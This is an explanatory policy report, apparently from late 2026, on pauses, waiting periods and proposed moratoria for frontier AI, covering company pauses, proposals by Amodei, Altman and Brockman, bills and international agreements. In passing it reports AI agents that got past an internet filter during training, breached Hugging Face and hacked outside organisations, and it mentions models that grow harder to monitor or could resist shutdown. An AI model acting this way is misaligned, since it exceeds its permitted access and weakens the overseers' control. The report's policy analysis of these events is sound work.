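On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each was also to announce by then a process for checking that its models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies aimed to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary, and these commitments don't give the auditors or the government a veto. A bad audit report could persuade a board to postpone a launch, but the board would decide.

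Three states have passed laws on frontier models. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties, and the Illinois law appears to be broadly similar. States can penalise companies that break these rules, but none of the three laws seems to require government approval before a launch.

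By early December 2026, only the federal export controls had taken a frontier model off the American market. The Center for American Progress wants lawmakers to give the president explicit power to restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It calls two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, early attempts at some of this, but neither had become law.

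## Companies' own pauses and the proposed waiting period between models

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their own work in 2026 without a government order. Their pauses applied to training and internal use, which the American pre-release review does not cover. But each company decided for itself when to resume, and outsiders mostly had to rely on its own account of what had stopped. In November, Dario Amodei asked Congress to make one kind of pause mandatory by requiring companies to wait before using a new model to help build its successor.

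| | OpenAI's September pause | Anthropic's pretraining delay | Anthropic's 14-day wait | Amodei's proposed legal wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic | Congress, then an agency |
| Coverage | Training, evaluation and tool use | Pre-training of the next model | Use of a new model to improve future ones | The same, at every company at or near the frontier |
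| Trigger | An agent that got past its internet limits | A higher internal standard | The end of training | The same, if the model is significantly more capable |
| Length | No date | At least six weeks | 14 days | 60 to 90 days |
| Default on expiry | No expiry | Training starts, unless Anthropic extends the delay | The model may join the research | The same, unless the agency extends the wait |
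| Exemptions | Less capable models | Smaller research projects | Safety and security work | Work that does not improve capabilities |
| Exit condition | OpenAI's confidence in new safeguards | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | None | None |

### What the companies stopped

In February, Anthropic weakened a commitment in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the rewritten policy, the company would no longer pause when it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading American companies are so closely matched that Anthropic might seldom have such a lead.

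In June Anthropic called for a different kind of pause. *When AI builds itself* described how the company was handing a growing share of AI development to its own models, and floated a global mechanism to slow or even halt the work. The mechanism would need the leading laboratories to take part and a credible way for them to show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine. The proposal wouldn't require Anthropic to slow down until the others agreed to do the same.

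The first real pauses came after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. It held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Any work done in August to prevent such escapes was evidently incomplete.

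The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, mention the pause in one sentence of the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. They write of "a real competitive cost" but don't say how long the pause lasted or what allowed the company to restart.

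OpenAI also halted the rollout of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the halt to 28 September and reports that OpenAI wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

Anthropic also began pausing work in the summer. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, it disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. It halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier training environments. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pre-training its next model from November to January. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if security and alignment weren't good enough by then.

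In the meantime, the company moved dozens of technical staff from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running finished models) to safety and security, and more than 100 others were to follow. It found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and began checking new algorithms, before using them in training, to see whether they would make a model harder to monitor.

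Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. Smaller research projects continued. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in his notes that they will make up for part of the lost time, but by no means all of it.

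### Amodei's proposals from June to November

In 2026 Amodei published three essays on policy, each time proposing controls at an earlier stage of a model's life. The first, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, appeared in June and dealt mainly with release. He argued that publishing safety plans was no longer enough and that frontier models needed something like aircraft certification. Qualified third parties would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only over one of these dangers, and there would be protection against political favouritism. He thought stricter rules might become necessary if AI came to resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aircraft.

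By September Amodei wanted companies to slow down, citing AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and the Hugging Face breach. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under his three-step plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

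He also said he had rejected a pause in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much, which left little for safety researchers to study. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists what he wanted companies to do with the time: improve monitoring and containment, make models safer, learn to see what happens inside them, and build tests that a clever model can't evade.

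The November essay outlines a federal law with five elements. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) ("Anthropic postpones pre-training of its next AI model by six weeks or more; CEO proposes five principles for regulation").

- *Risk assessment.* Companies would assess the risks when they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as at release, and would disclose serious incidents.
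- *Testing and auditing.* A government agency or licensed third party would test each model. The authorities could block its release, its internal use or further training if the risk was unacceptable.
- *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- *A waiting period.* For 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation.
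- *Pacing.* The authorities could block training or deployment of a model that reached a set level of capability without safeguards to match.

The second and fifth elements both allow a model to be blocked, but on different grounds. The second requires an examiner to find that the model is too dangerous, while the fifth would require the developer to show that its safeguards had kept up with the model's capabilities. If a model could plan a serious cyberattack, for instance, the developer might have to show that a foreign intelligence service couldn't steal the weights, even if nobody had yet seen the model do anything harmful.

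The powers over training and internal use would cover work done before launch, which the EU's AI Act and the American review mostly leave out. Most of the year's known incidents happened during tests, before any release decision.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, supports much of this but doubts that the first three elements would constrain companies much. He points out that the major companies already test their models and that a company could satisfy a risk-assessment rule only on paper. He says Anthropic itself writes one safety framework for California's law and keeps another for real use. Companies have also not given evaluators full access, partly to protect trade secrets. To address some of this, Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the new law. He also wants states to stay free to set stricter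 rules in most areas.

### How much a waiting period would slow things down

Companies have used AI models for years to filter training data and speed up calculations on their chips, and Amodei doesn't object to that. He fears that models will build their successors without human involvement or understanding, which he thinks they can't do yet but may be able to do soon. Because there is no sharp line between the two, he would slow the process with a waiting period between models, which an agency could lengthen substantially. La Nación notes that he compares this waiting period to the control rod in a nuclear reactor.

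Anthropic is trying a much shorter version. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, its staff will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. They can still use it for safety and security research once the company has checked that it is safe to run internally.

Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each generation of models, then stops all work on the next one for 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range. Generations would come 195 days apart instead of 120, so the loop would run at about 62 per cent of its former speed.

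Less is lost if people and older models keep working. If they work at a fraction *r* of the full pace during a wait of *W* days, and a generation normally takes *G* days, generations come this many days apart:

*G* + (1 − *r*) × *W*

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If so, staff without any AI would still work at about half that pace, so *r* would be roughly one half.

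| Wait | Days between generations if all work stops | Speed | Days between generations at half pace | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 120 | 100% | 120 | 100% |
| 14 days | 134 | 90% | 127 | 94% |
| 60 days | 180 | 67% | 150 | 80% |
| 75 days | 195 | 62% | 157.5 | 76% |
| 90 days | 210 | 57% | 165 | 73% |

The actual loss would probably be smaller than the half-pace figures, because the proposal doesn't stop staff from using the previous model. Anthropic's 14-day wait would then slow the company very little. But a fixed wait takes up a larger share of each generation as the loop speeds up. If AI help cut a generation to 30 days, and all other work stopped during the wait, a 75-day wait would reduce the loop to 29 per cent of its speed and a 14-day wait to 68 per cent. The rule would therefore slow the loop most in the situation that Amodei fears, provided that older models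 couldn't do most of the work by themselves.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues that the 14-day offer is absurdly small. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond Anthropic's control. Six 14-day waits would delay that by only 84 days, even if the company made no progress while waiting, whereas six 75-day waits would delay it by up to 450 days. Häggström objects that Amodei recommends the longer wait to Congress but won't adopt it without guarantees that competitors will do the same. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, unconditionally.

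Amodei could reply that a company which waits alone doesn't slow its rivals, and that even a short wait keeps a new model from starting on its successor the day it is finished, which gives people some time to study it first. Two weeks is probably too short for that. According to KTVU's list of incidents, Google disclosed only in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, and only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Google may have known earlier than it said. Still, a 14-day check would miss problems that take weeks or months to notice, and a 60-day check quite possibly would too.

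The scope of the exemption may matter as much as the length of the wait. For security reasons, Anthropic is using Claude to write replacements for software it used to get from outside suppliers. If a new model did that work during the wait and the code also made training faster, the company would have to decide whether this was security work or capability research, and at present nobody else has a say in that decision.

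### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how intelligent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to humans. The limits would apply even to perfectly aligned AI, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

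The thresholds resemble Amodei's fifth element, but the limit relative to people is new. Under Amodei's plan, a model with good enough safeguards could be as capable as its developer liked. Altman and Brockman would hold back even such a model, but they don't give a figure for the limit or say who would enforce it.

To measure capability, they suggest perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ", together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows it a passage one token at a time and records the probability *p* that it gave to each correct token beforehand. For *N* tokens,

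perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*)

Lower perplexity is better. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, the same as if it were guessing at random among eight tokens. If the probability is 1/4, the perplexity is 4.

A developer can calculate perplexity during training with little extra computation, and it usually improves smoothly, so reaching a threshold wouldn't come as a surprise. But companies could compare their scores only if they all used the same text, which none of their models had seen, and corrected for differences in how their models divide text into tokens. Like Europe's computing threshold, perplexity also doesn't capture what extra computing power adds during use, and it captures little of what post-training adds. A company close to its perplexity limit could spend its money on those improvements instead.

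There is also no perplexity score that means "as intelligent as a person". Language models have predicted the next word better than people for years, including models that were bad at most jobs. If one model has a perplexity of 4 and another has 3, nobody can work out from those scores how much more intelligent than a person either model is. Altman conceded that the proposal was "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

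OpenAI's test for passing the first threshold may be more useful because it doesn't require anyone to rank humans and machines on one scale. It would focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called on 22 November for shared measures of both progress and monitoring. A monitorability test would need a method that a model can't fool, and the companies don't claim to have one.

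Some politicians want a ban instead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Whoever enforced it would have the same trouble deciding which models were too intelligent.

### Who gains from a slowdown

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that the timing suited the company and that nobody outside could check its account, because no outsider saw the original November date for pre-training or will see the day it begins. Anthropic had already told investors in a filing of 26 October that it had postponed a training run by more than a month. Meanwhile, it launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of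 Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of Amodei's essay.

The post's author does believe that something was postponed, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. An important stock index was also adding Anthropic that day, which forces some funds to buy its shares and could explain much of the rise. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably lost a good part of its lead by holding back Mythos between February and June, though this is his own estimate.

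Verification is the harder problem, and embedded evaluators could help with it. In October, METR agreed with Anthropic to assess the company's models and safety practices. If METR's staff can see which models researchers are using, they could report whether Anthropic keeps to its 14 days. Someone else would still have to decide when the safeguards are good enough.

Rivals can also take advantage of a pause. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and one of its managers spoke in September of early signs of recursive self-improvement. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A company in that position has both honest and selfish reasons to want a law that binds everyone, and it is hard for outsiders to tell them apart.

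Critics use the term regulatory capture when an industry shapes its regulation to suit itself. In October 2025, David Sacks accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere. Even a sincere proposal can keep competitors out, however. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that large laboratories can afford many lawyers and would end up writing the rules. He adds that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who could switch it off.

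Amodei's law would not affect most start-ups, since it covers only companies at or near the frontier. But a newcomer would face the full cost once it got there, which could deter investors. The waiting period might do less to protect the leaders. If it applies only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own rule does, the leading company has to wait while a company that is catching up does not.

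Le Pogam's point about officials is stronger, because the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without published criteria. Amodei asked in June for safeguards against favouritism, and in November for clear procedures before any block. But a power to stop training would give officials more leverage over a company than a power to stop a launch, and they could use it without the public noticing.

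Companies could try to avoid legislation by agreeing among themselves to slow down, but that is risky under American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrain trade by agreement. A deal between OpenAI and Anthropic to release models less often would look much like a deal to limit production. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He suggested that governments convene the talks and grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. The difficulty is deciding what an exemption should cover. Shared tests and incident reports do little harm to customers, but companies could use an agreement on release dates to protect their profits as easily as to protect the public.

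OpenAI's shared standards would run into this problem sooner than Amodei's waiting period, because they start with cooperation between developers. A company makes no agreement with other developers when it pauses alone or obeys a statute. Companies can also lobby together for such a statute, since American courts generally protect joint appeals to government even when the resulting law would reduce competition. But an American law wouldn't bind developers in China, whose models Amodei estimates are 6 to 12 months behind.

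## Proposals for an international moratorium

No country's law can restrict developers everywhere, so campaigners have proposed worldwide bans. In March 2023 the signatories of an open letter asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan, aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. A draft treaty and a public statement calling for a prohibition both appeared in late 2025. In September 2026 two American lawmakers introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence at home and commit the United States to seeking a ban abroad.

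| | Letter of 2023 | *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Statement of 2025 | Draft treaty, 2025 | US bill of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | The laboratories, or governments if they refuse | National governments, then international bodies | Not stated | A coalition led by the United States and China | Congress, then a new department |
| Coverage | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Superintelligence, and AI that improves AI | Superintelligence | Training above a computing limit, and some research | Superintelligence; advanced AI during the pause |
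| Trigger | None; the pause was to start at once | New national laws | Not stated | Entry into the agreement | Passage of the law |
| Length | At least six months | 20 years | No date | No date | Permanent ban; pause with no date |
| Default on expiry | Freedom to train | Not stated | No expiry | No expiry | No expiry |
| Exemptions | Other AI development | AI within set limits | AI short of superintelligence | Existing models and small training runs | AI below the "advanced" level |
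| Exit condition | None | None fixed in advance | Scientific consensus and public support | Development that no longer risks catastrophe | Federal rules and a review process (pause only) |

### The six-month letter

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every important developer. If the laboratories didn't agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

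A laboratory that wanted to comply would have had trouble telling which systems counted as "more powerful" than GPT-4. OpenAI had not published the model's size or the computing power used to train it, and the letter gave no other measure.

Critics objected to the letter for different reasons. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research team, thought that only governments could make every team stop, and that letting governments pause technologies they didn't understand would set a terrible precedent. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, known for a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied that the signatories were preoccupied with imagined future risks and ignored the harm companies were already doing. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite,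 worldwide halt.

No major laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he presented this as the company's existing plan. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. The six months ended in September.

Governments and companies responded with statements and promises. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm from frontier AI. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused, since GPT-4 was alarming enough by itself to prompt a response.

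### A prohibition with two conditions

The institute's second appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, calls for a ban with no time limit. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports the attempt. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement in late 2025.

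The two appeals place the burden of proof differently. Supporters of the 2023 pause would have had to argue for extending it after six months, while the ban in the 2025 statement would remain until its opponents had persuaded both scientists and the public.

The statement does not explain how to measure either scientific consensus or public support. Someone would have to choose which scientists count and how much disagreement a "broad consensus" allows. If a poll found that 80 per cent of machine-learning researchers were satisfied but most specialists in AI safety were not, both sides could claim that the condition favoured them. Someone would also have to decide which countries' publics count, since Americans and Chinese might disagree. A treaty could settle these matters by naming a scientific panel and a voting rule, but that would be hard to do in a short statement meant to attract signatures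 from people of very different politics.

In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi reports the campaign's own polling of the public, in which 64 per cent agreed with the statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo. Support might fall if a real ban took away something people wanted.

The statement also leaves open how close to superintelligence a developer may come. The accompanying text describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A company could keep training increasingly capable models, maintaining that each one fell short of this description, until it trained one that met it.

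### MIRI's draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this problem by proposing to stop development well before superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and forbid dangerous research, but people could keep using current AI.

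The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23, and it allows training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under monitoring. The EU's AI Act also sets its threshold in FLOP, but at 10^25, and a company that exceeds it only takes on extra duties. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, or 20 times the proposed limit. GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23, so a developer could still train a model on that scale under monitoring.

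Small groups of chips would remain free of monitoring. The draft sets the line at the computing power of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training might use 40 per cent of that capacity. Sixteen of them would then manage

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second

At that speed, they would need 18 days to reach the monitored range and about five years to reach the banned one. Training a banned model sooner would require far more chips.

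A computing limit weakens as training methods improve. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models falls by roughly two thirds a year. If that continued for three years, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would match one of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today, which is more than GPT-4 took. Scher and colleagues therefore also want laws against research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. A method for training one model across many small, scattered groups of chips, for example, would make verification harder.

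The ban on research is probably the most intrusive part of the plan, because it would restrict what people may investigate and publish, including at universities that own few chips. It would also require officials to predict where a line of work might lead. American health officials struggled to do this when deciding which virus experiments their 2014 funding pause covered.

Parties to the proposed agreement would track AI chips, monitor their use and allow inspections when one party suspects another. A party could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, as under the 1963 test ban treaty, but with twelve months' notice instead of three. During that year it would have to help inspectors confirm that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. A government leaving to build such AI could hardly comply, and the other members could treat its refusal as a warning,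 with most of a year left to respond.

The agreement has no end date, so the coalition would have to agree on when the danger had passed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their plan does not yet exist.

### A 20-year term

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI, proposes national laws against superintelligence, AI systems that improve other AI systems, and systems that can break out of their confinement. The authors expect these laws to prevent superintelligence for 20 years if governments carry them out properly. International institutions would follow, to stop rivalry between states from undoing the laws. Only then would scientists try to develop transformative AI that people can control.

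The 20 years are a target, with no sunset clause to end the ban afterward. With a long fixed term, governments would know how long they had to build institutions, and investors would know not to expect a return from superintelligence soon. But nobody knows how long the safety work will take. If researchers finished in five years, people would wait another 15 for any benefits of superintelligence. If the work took 40, governments might relax after 20 because the promised period was over.

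### The Sanders and Casar bill

The American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

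The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence between their early summary and the bill they introduced three weeks later. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read strictly, that definition might have banned models already on sale. The introduced version covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to the sponsors' press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also include any system capable of disempowering humanity, however it performs on other tasks.

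The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to resist shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

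The pause would end once the department was running and had rules and a review process. Its length would depend on how fast officials worked and whether they wanted it to end. The 2025 suspension of biological research lasted longer than the policy that should have ended it. The pause could also end early if a president who disliked it appointed officials to write weak rules quickly.

Sanders also has a bill before Congress, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, that would halt construction of new AI data centres until national safeguards ensure that AI is safe, that workers share its gains, and that it doesn't raise electricity prices or damage the environment (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Officials can see a building site more easily than a training run, but companies would still be free to train models in existing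 data centres. The conditions about workers' gains and electricity prices could also keep the halt in force long after any safety problem was solved.

A few employees of the leading companies publicly endorsed the superintelligence ban. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. The bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

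### What other governments have signed

More people inside the industry have backed slowing down than a ban. *Pacing the Frontier*, from 1,386 industry employees, describes the pressure not to slow down unilaterally, which is an argument for some form of agreement, whether or not it includes a halt.

National leaders have asked for less than a moratorium. The appeal that Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026 asks companies for testing before deployment and governments for common standards. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the leaders did not ask for a slowdown. Hindustan Times adds that the appeal creates no agency or binding rules, so governments would still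 have to negotiate both.

Reports differ on whether France joined the appeal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories at launch, including the leaders of Germany, Spain, Canada and Australia and the president of the European Commission. France and Britain are not on the list. The appeal remained open, so other leaders may have joined later.

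Both countries signed a separate text in Paris on 9 November. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine governments, including Japan, Canada and the Netherlands, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI (BetaKit had counted ten companies). Google, Meta, xAI and the American and Chinese governments are not listed. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publication of non-sensitive test results, and protected channels for whistleblowers.

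The developers also promise to have ways of restricting, pausing or shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. But the declaration doesn't specify any danger that would oblige them to use these measures. The signatories also agree only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for sharing reports of serious incidents would help.

In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits for AI by the end of 2026. As of December 2026, there was no sign of such an agreement.

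Some civil-society groups think treaty talks are a distraction. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, said a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He argued that governments were losing control of the companies, not of the technology, and that the EU and the United States could already act under European law and existing laws against hacking. He told a news agency, in a report published by cash.ch as *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* ("Heads of state demand strict control of advanced AI"), that the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the recklessness. His approach would be quicker than a treaty in Europe and the United States, but it would do nothing about a laboratory in a country without such laws.

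### Washington and Beijing

An effective international moratorium would need the participation of the United States and China, and neither government has endorsed one. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. Trump has since resisted calls for stronger domestic oversight, and VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that he doesn't want to share America's technological lead with China.

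Chinese officials speak more favorably of international rules, but as a way to promote AI as well as control it. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would help poorer countries use AI. In May 2026 the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China and the United States should work together on AI's "development and governance", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. China is trying to catch up in AI, which gives it a reason to prefer this combination to a halt.

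Guo spoke after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between their governments on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described its purpose more narrowly, as a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors". Both governments can want that without slowing AI development at all. Their main earlier agreement on AI was also narrow. In 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons.

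The two leaders met again in Washington in late September and agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. As *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows, the governments' announcements are almost identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but kept its own.

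Campaigners use "superintelligence" for a future kind of AI that they want to ban, while the White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The difference could matter in a negotiation, because a ban on "super intelligence" in an American government document would, read literally, cover chatbots.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that before an incident channel could work, each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and would probably need technical staff to do this. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

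Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next round of talks was due in November. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced any results or confirmed that the round had taken place. So far the dialogue has produced two agreements to talk and a plan for a hotline. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow.

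### The dispute over a halt

Supporters of a moratorium point mainly to the size of the possible loss. The Straits Times reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, sees a more than 10 per cent chance that AI will kill humanity by the end of the decade. A government would ground a fleet of aircraft over a far smaller risk of disaster. Even people who expect AI to do a great deal of good can favour waiting, because a delay would postpone those benefits, whereas extinction would end them.

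Sanders and Casar also argue that companies have shown they won't stop by themselves. They cite promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if their technology became too dangerous without adequate safeguards, and a similar promise by Anthropic (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). In early September, they said none of the three had taken meaningful steps to honour these promises. That was harsh on OpenAI, which had paused some training in August, and both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped more work later in the year. But each company chose what to stop and when to restart, which is what the bill's sponsors object to.

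Sanders answers the objection that China would carry on by pointing out that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison supports his case in one respect, because the two men distrusted each other's systems as much as today's leaders do. But Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in 1987 to destroy missiles that both sides already had and could count, whereas a moratorium on superintelligence would require the United States and China to give up something that neither has built and that each may hope to build first.

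Opponents mostly accept that AI is dangerous but doubt that a halt would make it safer. Amodei, who prefers a slower pace to a halt, fears that authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI while other countries had stopped. Some critics doubt that a pause would gain much time, because developers might catch up quickly once it ended. Some also object on political grounds, much as Ng did in 2023. An authority that could ban computing above a certain scale and certain lines of research would have a great deal of power, and the governments running it might misuse that power or keep the best AI for their own armed forces.

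Scher and colleagues would answer the first of these points with verification, which is central to their plan because they assume the parties won't trust one another. Their draft is less persuasive on why the United States and China would join. McGuire notes that the United States is ahead, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A halt would roughly freeze that gap, which China might see as accepting second place and the United States as giving up the chance to extend its lead. To join, each government would have to fear the race more than losing it, and by December 2026 neither had said it did.

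## Detecting and deterring violations across borders

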